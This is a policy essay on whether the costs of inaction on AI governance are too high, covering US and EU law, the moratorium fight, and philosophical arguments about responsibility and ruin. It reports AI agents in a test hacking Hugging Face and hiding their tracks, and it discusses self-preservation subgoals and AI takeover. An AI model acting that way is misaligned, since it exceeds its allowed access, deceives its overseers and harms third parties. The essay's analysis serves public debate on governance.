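# Whether the Costs of Inaction on AI Governance Are Too High to Bear, and Who Is Responsible for the Outcome

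## The claim and the argument behind it

AI governance means the laws, institutions, standards and company rules that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Many researchers, officials and executives believe that the present rules are too weak for what AI may soon be able to do, that leaving them unchanged risks losses no society could bear, and that the people now in charge must prevent those losses. Others argue that early rules and slower development also have serious drawbacks, and that the evidence does not yet justify them.

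Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, argued for urgency in a post on X on 22 November 2026. "Superintelligence is arriving," he wrote, and "how humanity acts over the next year will have great consequence" for the world that follows. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes much of the post. Wang did not ask for a law, but Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress from Arizona, did so the same day. According to Common Dreams, she asked how many more engineers would have to warn of "the catastrophic consequences of inaction" before Congress regulated the industry, and said that Congress could not wait until 2027. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies today's AI, had already given lawmakers a deadline in September: "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year." NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey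 Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026) reports that he also called a recent break-in a "little Chernobyl". In that break-in, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) belonging to the company OpenAI hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI, and tried to erase their tracks.

One opponent, Ravi Kumar S, who heads the technology services company Cognizant, wrote in the company's *AI Builder Brief* (2026) that "slowing the AI frontier won't make us safer."

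Ansari and Kumar disagree less directly than it seems, because she was complaining mainly about missing rules and he about slower development of the technology. In much of the public quarrel, the two sides are likewise arguing about different problems.

### Frontier AI and its pace

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time and the few companies that train it. The main American companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* reports that their heads, along with Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia, signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump in September. The newest models in mid-November included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Neon, all of which appear in *AI #195*, the blogger Zvi's weekly survey. Chinese models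 have stayed only a few months behind the leading American ones, according to Mint's *Data-centre slowdown*.

Governing these companies can mean very different things. The accord is not binding. Transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. A stricter regime, similar to aviation safety regulation, would have outside testers examine each powerful model and allow a government to block its release. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes both kinds of regulation and asks for the stricter one. He also counts export controls on chips among the measures already tried. Courts govern AI too, when they make a company pay for harm its product has done.

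Much of the current alarm concerns recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps to design and train a more capable successor, which then does the same. The feared or hoped-for result is superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the most capable people in virtually every field of thought. It remains hypothetical, and there is no agreed test for it. Hinton told reporters that AI had reached the point of designing better AI, while Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* states that no AI has yet developed a successor fully on its own, and that this is not inevitable. They can both be right, because AI already writes code, runs experiments and analyses results for the people who build the next model, but people are still involved in the process. The dispute is over how long that will last and whether anyone should be allowed to remove them.

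Recent results in mathematics show how fast AI is advancing. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 model impressed people in the field by solving the hardest problems in a contest for American high-school students. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts claiming solutions to 377 open questions. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had gone unproven for 167 years. His proof has passed several important computer checks, and independent mathematicians consider it almost certainly valid, according to Scientific American reporting cited in The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'*.

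Mathematics is a favourable case for AI because a computer can check a proof, unlike a hospital's staffing plan. But models have improved similarly at programming. Amodei says that in four years they went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies.

Everyday use lags far behind. The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026) cites research from the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis, which found that generative AI was used in 5.7 per cent of total working hours in August 2025. That share has probably risen in the more than a year since. Still, Mint's columnist, writing after the 722 manuscripts came out, had to demand a human because a bank's chatbot could not sort out a funds transfer. This lag delays mass job loss, which requires ordinary firms to reorganise their work around AI, but it does not delay the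 danger from a self-improving model inside a laboratory.

### Delay and caution

Complaints about "delay" may refer to rules or to AI. Delaying governance means postponing rules while AI development continues. Slowing AI, which its advocates often call pacing, means delaying the arrival of more capable models, whether by law, by agreement or by a company's own choice.

Suppose Congress is considering a bill that would require outside tests of every frontier model before release, and one company is about to start its largest training run yet. A senator must decide whether to vote to pass the bill now or leave it for later, and whether to press the company to hold off or let it go ahead.

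She might pass the bill and let the run proceed, opposing both delays. NDTV's opinion piece *The AI Revolution* comes close to this position, calling international rules essential and a halt unrealistic. She might instead pass the bill and press for a slower run, as Ansari and Amodei would, though they differ greatly on how much slower. Trump is closer to rejecting the bill and letting the run proceed, since he favours "self-policing" and has resisted anything that might hinder the industry.

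David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, defends the seemingly odd position of leaving the bill alone while asking the company to wait. He told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down on their own, and he wants product liability, rather than an approval regime, to discipline them (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

The two decisions affect each other. Tests take time, so a testing law may slow AI a little even if nobody intended it to, and a legal limit on how fast AI is developed is itself a rule. But an argument for one decision is not by itself an argument for the other.

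The term "slowing" is also vague about degree. Emilie Schario, an engineering executive at the software company Anaconda, told IT Brew in *The industry wants AI to slow down* that she doubted people agreed on what the word meant. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, wants companies to stop training new frontier models immediately. Dean Ball, who signed an open letter in favour of pacing, has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate", as quoted in Zvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Ball's version would still let AI development accelerate, though somewhat less than it otherwise might, so an objection to one of these proposals may not apply to the other.

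"Caution" is ambiguous in the same way. It can mean caution in building AI, as when a developer who is unsure what a model will do tests it for longer and releases it later, or caution in regulating AI, as when a legislator who is unsure what a rule will do writes a narrower one or waits. Roger Williams, a Republican congressman from Texas, meant caution in regulating when he said in The Straits Times' *'I'm not a doomer'* that Congress should be "careful that we don't get too much government drama".

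Amodei's history shows that a person can be cautious about building AI with or without being cautious about regulating it. In 2023 and 2024 he wanted AI companies to build carefully, but he also feared that detailed laws would create pointless paperwork and miss the real dangers, so he favoured little more than disclosure rules. By 2026 he thought the risks were definite enough for binding law. He had become less cautious about regulating because he was more worried about what companies were building. According to Constantin, Sacks would keep the caution in building but still refuse an approval regime. An appeal to caution therefore does little to settle whether to regulate unless the speaker also says which mistake would be worse.

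### The argument in five premises

Defenders of the claim rarely set out all its parts. It needs at least these:

1. Without further governance, advanced AI could cause losses from which society could not recover.
2. The chance to prevent those losses shrinks with time.
3. Measures available now cost less than the losses they avert.
4. The evidence at hand is enough to justify those measures.
5. Identifiable actors alive now have the power to take them, and are therefore responsible for the outcome.

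The claim that the costs are "too high to bear" depends on premise 1. Without it, the losses may still be very large, but they would be the kind that governments ordinarily weigh against other things and sometimes accept. Premise 2 is why action is urgent. If the chance to act did not shrink, waiting would do almost no harm, and lawmakers would know more when they voted.

Premise 3 includes an easily overlooked claim about effectiveness. A measure that averts nothing is not worth its costs, however small, so Kumar can reject the premise without discussing the costs of a slowdown.

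Premise 4 is partly about facts and partly about how much proof to require before legislating. John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, said after hearing Hinton that even a 1 per cent chance of AI becoming a superior, independent species would have to be taken seriously, as SBS's *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실* (2026) reports. A colleague could accept the same facts and still want more proof.

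How much evidence a policy needs also depends on how much harm it would do if the risks turned out to be exaggerated. *Should we pace AI self improvement*, an essay on the Noahpinion blog, recommends "low-regret" policies, which would do little harm in that case. Such policies can be justified on weaker evidence than a ban could.

The "therefore" in premise 5 needs its own argument. Being able to prevent something does not always make a person responsible for it, especially when dozens of others would also have to act.

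### Who rejects what

The most radical camp accepts all five premises. PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September to ban superintelligence and create a federal agency for advanced AI. The bill would also pause advanced development until federal safety rules exist. Amodei and others who favour pacing accept the five premises in a milder form, but disagree with Sanders about which measures are worth their drawbacks. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

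Premise 1 has the most varied opponents. Trump dismisses the insiders' warnings as a "HOAX", according to The Week's *Could regulations reduce the risk from Artificial Intelligence?*. Most others who reject irrecoverable loss still want some regulation. Senator Mark Warner finds talk of human extinction "over the top", but he worries that swarms of agents could take over a banking or water system, and he wanted safety standards in law by the end of the year. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won't* predicts "crisis risks", which may kill people without ending civilisation, and calls for regulation to address them. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* makes a similar case, arguing that software without a will of its own can still do terrible damage in the hands of criminals or governments.

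On the left, the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein denies that superintelligence is coming and sees the danger in the people who control the technology. Some progressives suspect AI companies of promoting stories of all-powerful machines to distract from pollution and lost jobs. These critics don't have to defend inaction, but they do have to argue for rules by comparing harms and costs in the ordinary way. That argument may well succeed, but it will not support a ban as readily.

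Few people reject premise 2 outright. Williams comes close when he proposes letting private companies compete and grow first, because this assumes that Congress can still step in afterwards.

Supporters of fast development focus their objections on premise 3, the claim about cost, for several reasons. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, warned that if Congress rushed into an emergency session to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China," according to a CNBC report reposted as Formosa Deportiva's *Washington scrambles to meet calls for AI guardrails*. Huang's advice, in the Guardian report quoted by Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026), was "Run as fast as you can." *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a more philosophical argument. It treats the risk from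 AI as a risk to the eight billion people alive today, and concludes that we must weigh it against the billions of lives AI could save or greatly improve. On this reasoning, one can accept that the danger of catastrophe is real and still oppose slowing down.

People who doubt premise 4 often still recommend action. The Korea Times editorial *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026) finds no expert consensus behind extinction scenarios and attributes the recent incidents to poor oversight and engineering, which known security practices can mitigate. It still urges Congress to require confidential disclosure of dangerous capabilities and to clarify liability. The editorial thus treats the evidence as strong enough to justify some binding law but not panic, which is a more useful answer than a plain yes or no.

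The Washington Post's editorial board, whose argument The Week summarises, objects to both of the last two premises. It sees no point in regulating an "unknowable future" when lawsuits can already make companies afraid to be reckless, and it resents the suggestion that all of humanity shares responsibility for what a few corporations build. Ezra Klein of the New York Times replied that punishing the culprits will not help if AI runs amok. His reply holds only for losses on the scale of premise 1, because after a smaller harm, such as a hacked company or a botched medical product, people are still alive to sue and to pay damages.

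The objection to premise 5, which concerns the power to act, is that nobody has enough of it alone. NDTV's piece doubts that one country can slow down safely while others continue. Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, described developers as trapped in a race in which even the worried ones fear that a rival will pull ahead. Wang disagrees. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reproduces a message he wrote the day after his first post, which says "This path is not inevitable" and adds that leaders matter more than ever. Fithian had noticed that Wang's original essay did not say that Meta would slow down or that a government should make it do so.

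## What counts as inaction

Inaction on AI governance means that those with the power to add binding rules or public capacity, such as an agency that can test models, add neither. Even if no legislature ever passed another AI statute, AI companies would still be subject to existing law, so victims could sue them and prosecutors could charge them. How dangerous inaction is therefore depends on how much of the problem existing law already covers.

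### What existing law reaches and misses

"Most laws can govern most AI use cases most of the time," the legal scholar Simon Chesterman wrote in Just Security. A lender that rejects someone because of an algorithm must still obey lending law, and a company selling diagnostic software must still satisfy the medical device regulator. But sector rules like these apply to particular uses, so they mostly don't cover a frontier model that its developer is still training or testing.

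The July break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test of this kind, and lawyers have since argued about which laws, if any, it broke.

Criminal law looks weak here. The main American statute against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to knowingly access a computer without authorisation. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who’s legally responsible?* (2026), saw no sign that the companies had directed their agents to enter anyone's network, and thought it would be hard to attribute an agent's intentions to its maker. Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026), a legal analysis, suggests that the act's clause on reckless damage could offer a way around this problem. OpenAI had weakened its models' safeguards for the test while leaving them one indirect link to the internet, which a prosecutor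 might well call reckless. But the clause still requires somebody to have accessed the computer intentionally, so Raj's objections still apply.

FBI director Kash Patel told a congressional hearing that the bureau should pursue people who build models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". That would not cover accidents, which are what many people fear most from advanced AI.

Civil suits have better prospects, because the burden of proof is lower and the victim only has to show carelessness. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told AFP that some people want AI companies to be strictly liable when an agent breaks out, even if they took every reasonable precaution. Others, he said, would ask whether the company could have foreseen the accident. Foreseeability gets easier to prove with each incident. Ryan Calo of the University of Washington said in The Straits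 Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* that it "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen". But a liability rule has no effect unless a victim sues, and the head of Hugging Face said at the end of July that his company would not take legal action for the time being.

Consumer protection law has been the most ambitious tool. Florida sued OpenAI in June for allegedly misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, and in September it asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight more states sued OpenAI in October. Among other things, they asked for an order against self-improving models unless the company can ensure they share human values. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*, which describes these suits, reported in November that Florida's motion was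 still pending.

On 12 November four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop five companies from developing or deploying new models. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on a California statute against unfair business practices. The groups allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's computer systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Advocacy Groups Sue AI Giants to Freeze New Models* (2026). Private plaintiffs under this statute must have lost money or property, so the groups also claim that the threat forced them to divert resources from other work. State attorneys general face fewer such hurdles. Wilf-Townsend, a Georgetown law professor, told MLex (2026) that consumer protection statutes are "most flexible" when attorneys general use them.

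If a court granted even one of these orders, existing law would reach much further into frontier AI than it has so far, and the case for a new statute would weaken somewhat. Even then, no general American law would require a company to get permission before training or releasing a frontier model. Courts usually learn of a danger after it has hurt someone, and the threat of damages deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. The nonprofits quote a stock-market filing in which Anthropic warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident.

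Governments may not hear about smaller incidents. LawAI, a legal research institute, found it "far from clear" whether the transparency laws of California, New York and Illinois required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach.

### Whether the United States is inactive

*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that US state legislators introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly twice as many as the year before, and enacted almost 150. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, counted 1,134 bills and 131 new laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). On either count, about one bill in eight or nine became law.

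Much of this law governs what people do with AI. Nearly every state prohibits fake intimate images of real people, and Congress also requires online platforms to remove such images when a victim notifies them. More than half of states restrict deceptive AI-generated campaign material, though federal courts have blocked the rules in Hawaii and California on free-speech grounds. Illinois has a law against discriminatory AI in hiring, and Tennessee protects artists against imitations of their voices.

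A ban on fake nude images does not address the danger of a model escaping from a test. The three state laws on frontier developers matter more to that danger than most of the other statutes put together, even though they are mainly about disclosure. Congress has passed no law on frontier safety, so "inaction" fairly describes its record on frontier AI, though not the United States' overall record on AI.

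Both sides of the argument can accurately cite the same figures. A company that operates nationwide sees too much law because it has to comply with all of those statutes, whichever harm they address. Someone worried about losing control of an AI model sees hardly any law because few of the statutes apply to that risk.

### Four kinds of inaction

Critics use the word for at least four kinds of conduct, and each calls for a different defence.

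Neglect means leaving a risk unaddressed without having considered it. The gap LawAI found in the reporting laws may have begun as neglect, if nobody drafting them imagined an AI agent breaking into another company during a test. Legislators have been able to imagine this since July, so leaving the gap open now would be a choice.

A reasoned decision to wait is different, because the legislature has considered a possible rule and held off for a reason it can state. Ideally, it also says what would change its mind. Chesterman, writing before the European Union adopted its AI Act, thought it was rational for small countries to wait, since they have to take their rules from larger markets anyway. He also observed that most governments worry more about overregulating than underregulating, because strict rules might drive innovation elsewhere.

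A legislature that postpones a protection has already decided that it is worth having. Companies may have spent money preparing for it and the public may be counting on it, so the legislature owes them an explanation for the delay.

Blocking means stopping somebody else from making or enforcing a rule. The result is inaction, but the blocker has to act, because holding back a determined legislature takes lawsuits, funding conditions or private pressure.

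### The ten-year moratorium

In June 2025 Senate Republicans proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. Ted Cruz of Texas championed it. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) names Microsoft and Meta among the companies that wanted it, along with two White House advisers, Michael Kratsios and David Sacks. They mainly objected to a patchwork of state rules. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*, which is sympathetic to the moratorium, warned that its removal would leave nearly 100 state AI laws in force, with nearly 1,000 more pending.

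The sponsors tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Democratic senator Maria Cantwell said states would have had to choose between enforcing their AI protections and accepting the funds. Seventeen Republican governors, 40 attorneys general, and think tanks on both the right and the left opposed the moratorium.

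Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, objected that Congress had passed nothing to replace the state laws. Until it passed its own protections for children and privacy, she said in MeriTalk, "we can’t block states from making laws that protect their citizens". She and Cruz agreed on a compromise that would have cut the period to five years and exempted certain state laws, Inside Privacy reports, but it collapsed during an all-night session. Cantwell had attacked the compromise, telling IAPP that it would give technology companies a new shield against both litigation and regulation.

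On 1 July the Senate struck the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. Many senators voted to strike it because it had already lost, and even Cruz voted with them, so the margin doesn't mean that all 99 wanted states to regulate AI.

For someone worried about AI, the moratorium would have been worse than Congress doing nothing. Its supporters had a reason for it and limited it to ten years, but it was more than a decision to wait, because it would have stopped Tennessee from acting too. If Cantwell was right about litigation, it would also have removed some of the existing law that makes waiting tolerable.

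### Executive Order 14365

Trump returned to the question in an executive order of 11 December 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). He argues that fifty different sets of rules make compliance harder, especially for start-ups, and that some states impermissibly regulate commerce beyond their borders. He also objects to Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, which he says may force models to give false results. His underlying concern is a race "with adversaries for supremacy", which he thinks American companies can win only if they are free of cumbersome regulation.

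The order cannot void a state law by itself. Instead, it directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the commerce secretary to list the "onerous" laws and deny states that have them some of their remaining broadband money, and told agencies to consider attaching similar conditions to other grants. The Justice Department announced its task force in January. A broader Super Intelligence Task Force has since taken over that work, and National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that the new task force's duties include advising on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation".

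Trump's order also counts as blocking, but it is better argued than the moratorium. Trump gave his reasons in public and presented the measures as a stopgap until Congress adopts a "minimally burdensome national standard". The order also requires his advisers' proposal for that standard to leave alone otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, data centres and the states' own use of AI. Its weak point is that the stopgap can last a very long time, because its end depends on Congress. Nearly a year later there is still no national standard, though the House has a candidate in the FRONTIER Act.

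State officials reject the premise that uniform rules require taking away states' authority. In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress for a federal law that would mandate safety testing and incident reporting while leaving that authority intact, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026).

### The memo against Utah's bill

Utah's HB 286 was a modest bill from Doug Fiefia, a Republican who once worked in sales at Google. It covered developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and put its heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year. Those larger developers would have had to publish a safety plan, report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, and publish a child protection plan if minors were likely to use their chatbots. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*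 (2026) adds that whistleblowers would have gained a right to sue.

The White House's *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), a one-sentence memo dated 12 February, calls the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's agenda but gives no reason. A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that officials had privately pressed Fiefia for two weeks without proposing any change that would satisfy them. In KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026), the bill's state Senate sponsor said that the White House had raised national security concerns, but he did not explain them. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, doubted that national security was the reason, because Sacks had pushed to loosen controls on selling advanced chips to China.

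The governor, Spencer Cox, argued that regulation belonged to the states and said he would get involved once companies started selling "sexualized chatbots to kids in my state". More than 50 Republican legislators from 22 states asked Trump to ease the pressure, and according to Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), they pointed to the exceptions in his executive order. Their argument was politically fair but legally weak, because the child safety exception limits only what the president's advisers may propose to Congress.

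HB 286 cleared a House committee without dissent but later died. It had stalled at the beginning of February, before the memo but around the time officials were privately pressing Fiefia, so the pressure probably mattered, though other causes are possible. The White House did not stop all AI regulation in Utah. Cabrera (2026), in *As White House blocks Utah AI bill*, reports that bills on deepfakes and companion chatbots were still advancing two weeks later.

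The opposition to HB 286 is the hardest case here to defend, because nobody outside the White House can tell whether the objections were good. Trump explained his reasons for the executive order, so anyone can dispute them.

### Europe's postponement

The European Union has postponed the strictest duties in its AI Act, which apply to "high-risk" systems. They now take effect in December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and in August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover. The European Commission argued that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. That is a reasonable ground for delay, since companies can hardly meet unfinished standards.

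Viktor Mayer-Schönberger of Oxford and Urs Gasser of the Technical University of Munich recount, in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, that commentators saw pressure from the Trump administration behind the decision to revise the Act. Groups such as Access Now and European Digital Rights warned that giving in to that pressure would undermine hard-won protections. This explanation and the official one can both be true. If the standards arrive and the Commission still asks for more time, the official reason will be less convincing.

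The postponement matters less to frontier AI than it may seem, because it did not change the Act's separate duties on developers of general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025. It is also the only one of these cases in which a legislature delayed its own law and set new dates for it without blocking anyone else's.

### Not acting as a decision

Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser argue more broadly against those who say that it is too early to regulate AI and that we should wait until things are clearer. They compare waiting to letting pollution run its course before cleaning it up. They write that not acting is "not just a pause but a decision", because society changes in the meantime.

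This seems right about waiting, postponing and blocking, but less obviously right about neglect, where nobody decided anything. Calling something a decision also does not make it a bad one. A doctor who monitors a slow-growing tumour instead of operating has made a decision, and often the correct one. Their argument implies that people who wait must give reasons, just as people who regulate must, and answer for the results.

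Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser also reject as a fallacy the dilemma that many legislators believe they face. If lawmakers act now, they may pass rules against the wrong danger, like the early railway authorities who worried that passengers would suffocate above 20 miles an hour and neglected exploding pressure vessels. If they wait, they may lose their chance to govern the technology. The two argue that a legislature gets more than one attempt, because people can change laws as they learn more.

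That answers the demand for a perfect rule. It is less reassuring about bad rules because, as the two professors admit, agreement is hard to reach, institutions prefer stability, and rules tend to outlast the evidence for them. Their argument is also consistent with Europe revising its law, provided the revision reflects something Europe has learned. A ten-year ban on state laws would be much harder to reconcile with their argument, because letting fifty states try different rules is one of the few ways to find out which rules work.

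### Doing and allowing harm

Many people feel that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. Philosophers call this the distinction between doing and allowing harm. On this view, someone who pushes a child into a pond does something worse than a passer-by who fails to pull the child out, even if the child drowns either way. The philosopher James Rachels denied that the difference matters in itself. In his example, one man drowns his young cousin in the bath for an inheritance. Another plans to do the same, but his cousin slips, hits his head and drowns while the man watches. Rachels thought the second man was no better than the first.

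If the distinction between doing harm and allowing it does matter, it seems to favour a legislature that leaves AI alone. When a company's model causes a disaster, the company does the harm and Congress merely allows it. But when Congress passes a law that keeps a useful medical tool from patients, Congress seems to do the harm itself. Someone who thinks doing harm is much worse than allowing it will therefore lean against regulation before looking at any evidence.

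But blocking a law is harder to classify as allowing harm. The philosopher Jeff McMahan discusses a boy who holds back a flood with his finger in a dike. If the boy leaves, he allows the flood, but if somebody else drags him away, that person comes much closer to causing it. The moratorium would have stopped states from regulating, and the executive order tries to, so both resemble dragging the boy away. Europe held back its own rules for a while, which is more like the boy leaving. The administration's supporters can reply that most state laws prevent no harm. That may be true, but it concerns whether the laws work, not who is merely standing by.

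The distinction between doing harm and allowing it has a more basic problem when applied to legislatures. Much of its appeal comes from cases about private people, who would have no lives of their own if they had to prevent every harm they could. A lifeguard can't use that excuse, because he took a job whose purpose is to prevent drowning. If he says he only allowed someone to drown, he is admitting that he failed to do his job. Legislatures are more like the lifeguard than a passer-by, because protecting the public is a large part of what they are for. In a 2005 article on the death penalty, the legal scholars Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule went further and argued that the distinction makes little sense for governments at all, since they are always choosing between one set of rules and another.

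The comparison with a lifeguard is limited because he watches one pool, while Congress faces hundreds of dangers at once and cannot legislate against them all. Its duty to protect people also covers those whom a bad rule would hurt, including the patients still waiting for that medical tool. Congress must therefore examine the danger and compare the harm a rule would prevent with the burdens it would impose, but it doesn't have to pass every bill meant to improve safety. If it then decides not to pass the bill, it cannot defend itself by saying that it did nothing.

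## When a loss is too high to bear

Governments routinely accept terrible losses. They keep roads open, for example, even though cars kill people every day. Premise 1 therefore has to describe a kind of loss that a society should refuse to risk, not just one it regrets. People who call the costs of inaction "too high to bear" seem to mean one of three things.

Some people who call a loss too high to bear mean that the expected loss, its size multiplied by its probability, is large. Others mean ruin, a loss from which recovery is impossible, so no later gain can make up for it. Still others object to imposition. They think nobody may force certain losses on people who never agreed to them, however much everyone else gains.

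### One island, three rankings

Suppose an island of 1,000 adults can adopt a new technology in three ways, all equally profitable.

| Plan | What happens | Expected deaths | Could it wipe out the islanders? | Did the people at risk agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 1% chance that all 1,000 die | 10 | Yes | Yes, all of them |
| Volunteers | 20 workers die installing it | 20 | No | Yes, all of them |
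| Downstream | Waste kills 5 residents | 5 | No | No, nobody asked them |

Someone who cares only about expected loss will rank the volunteer plan last, because it kills the most people on average. Someone who cares about ruin will rank the gamble last, because it is the only plan that might leave no islanders alive. Someone who objects to imposition will reject the downstream plan, although it kills the fewest.

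Human extinction would be objectionable on all three grounds, which may be why people who fear it rarely separate them. A 1 per cent chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 80 million lives, humanity could not recover, and hardly anyone has agreed to the risk. Wray (2026) writes in *AI companies shouldn't wait for failure to build safeguards* that the effects of a leading system will reach "people who never helped develop it".

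For smaller losses, it matters which meaning someone has in mind, because gains count differently under each. A big enough gain can outweigh any expected loss. No gain can make up for ruin after it happens, though a person might still accept a very small chance of ruin for a good reason. If imposition is forbidden outright, no gain can excuse it.

However, neither the rule against ruin nor the rule against imposition can be absolute. Every driver imposes a small risk of death on pedestrians, so a total ban on imposing risk would rule out driving. We tolerate driving because nearly everyone benefits from it, the risk to each person is small, and drivers must follow common rules and compensate the people they hurt. A company training a frontier model can't offer the same defence if the model might kill everyone, because nobody would be left to compensate. A total ban on risking ruin fails too,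 since refusing to build AI might leave us without a defence against some future plague. Both rules therefore need a threshold, and we can't apply one without some idea of how likely the loss is.

### Which losses would be permanent

The losses that people fear from AI differ greatly in how far society could recover from them.

Everyday harms from AI include bad medical advice from a chatbot, fake nude images and biased hiring. Some of these harms are permanent for the victim, who may even die, but society survives and can pay compensation or fix the product. Disruption of work could do much more harm and damage a whole generation's prospects, but a government that can still tax and spend can support people who lose their jobs, so society could in principle recover from this too.

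Concentration of power is harder to classify. Wray worries that a handful of companies may capture most of the wealth from AI, leaving the public too poor to take part in the economy. Voters could reverse that by taxing the companies or breaking them up, as long as votes still count. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, who might refuse an order. But if a small group could replace them with obedient machines, its power might become permanent.

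Losses from AI misuse span almost the whole range of severity. A company usually recovers from a hack. At the other extreme, Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, imagines a data centre full of Nobel-level AI biochemists inventing a virus ten times deadlier than smallpox.

Loss of control doesn't require a malicious person. In *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, Ma (2026) reports Hinton's explanation that an AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people". A subgoal is a step towards a goal someone has given the AI. Staying switched on is an obvious example, since the AI can't finish its task if people turn it off.

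Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September, defines an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth. A president who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as one person trying to stop the US military. Christiano thinks many people would probably die, but he would regard a takeover as the end of human self-determination even if nobody died. In his September statement, quoted in Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, he expects that without better methods we would "permanently lose control" of a superintelligence.

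By this definition, loss of control is ruin, and extreme forms of misuse and concentration of power could be too. The other losses on the list may still be too high to bear in one of the other two senses.

Breakthrough Journal objects that the safety debate has focused on extinction and neglected more plausible catastrophes. Its example is a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, a think tank, which ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads. Those warheads could still kill hundreds of millions of people, perhaps billions, and the journal is right that the study's conclusion should not reassure a policymaker. Extinction is also a poor dividing line because a permanent takeover that killed nobody would still be ruin. It makes more sense to ask whether the survivors could recover, though even a recoverable disaster may have an enormous expected loss.

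### Growth against extinction

If AI might make everyone rich and might also kill everyone, how much risk is worth taking? The Stanford economist Charles Jones gives the most explicit answer in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). He treats the question as one of expected welfare, so his answer belongs to the first of the three meanings.

In his simpler model, society chooses how long to run an advanced AI. Each year of use raises consumption per person by a rate g, and each year also carries a probability δ of ending the world. After T years, consumption has grown from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity is still alive is e^(−δT). Society picks the T that maximises

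e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)),

where u is the welfare a person gets from a year of life at that level of consumption, and death counts as zero.

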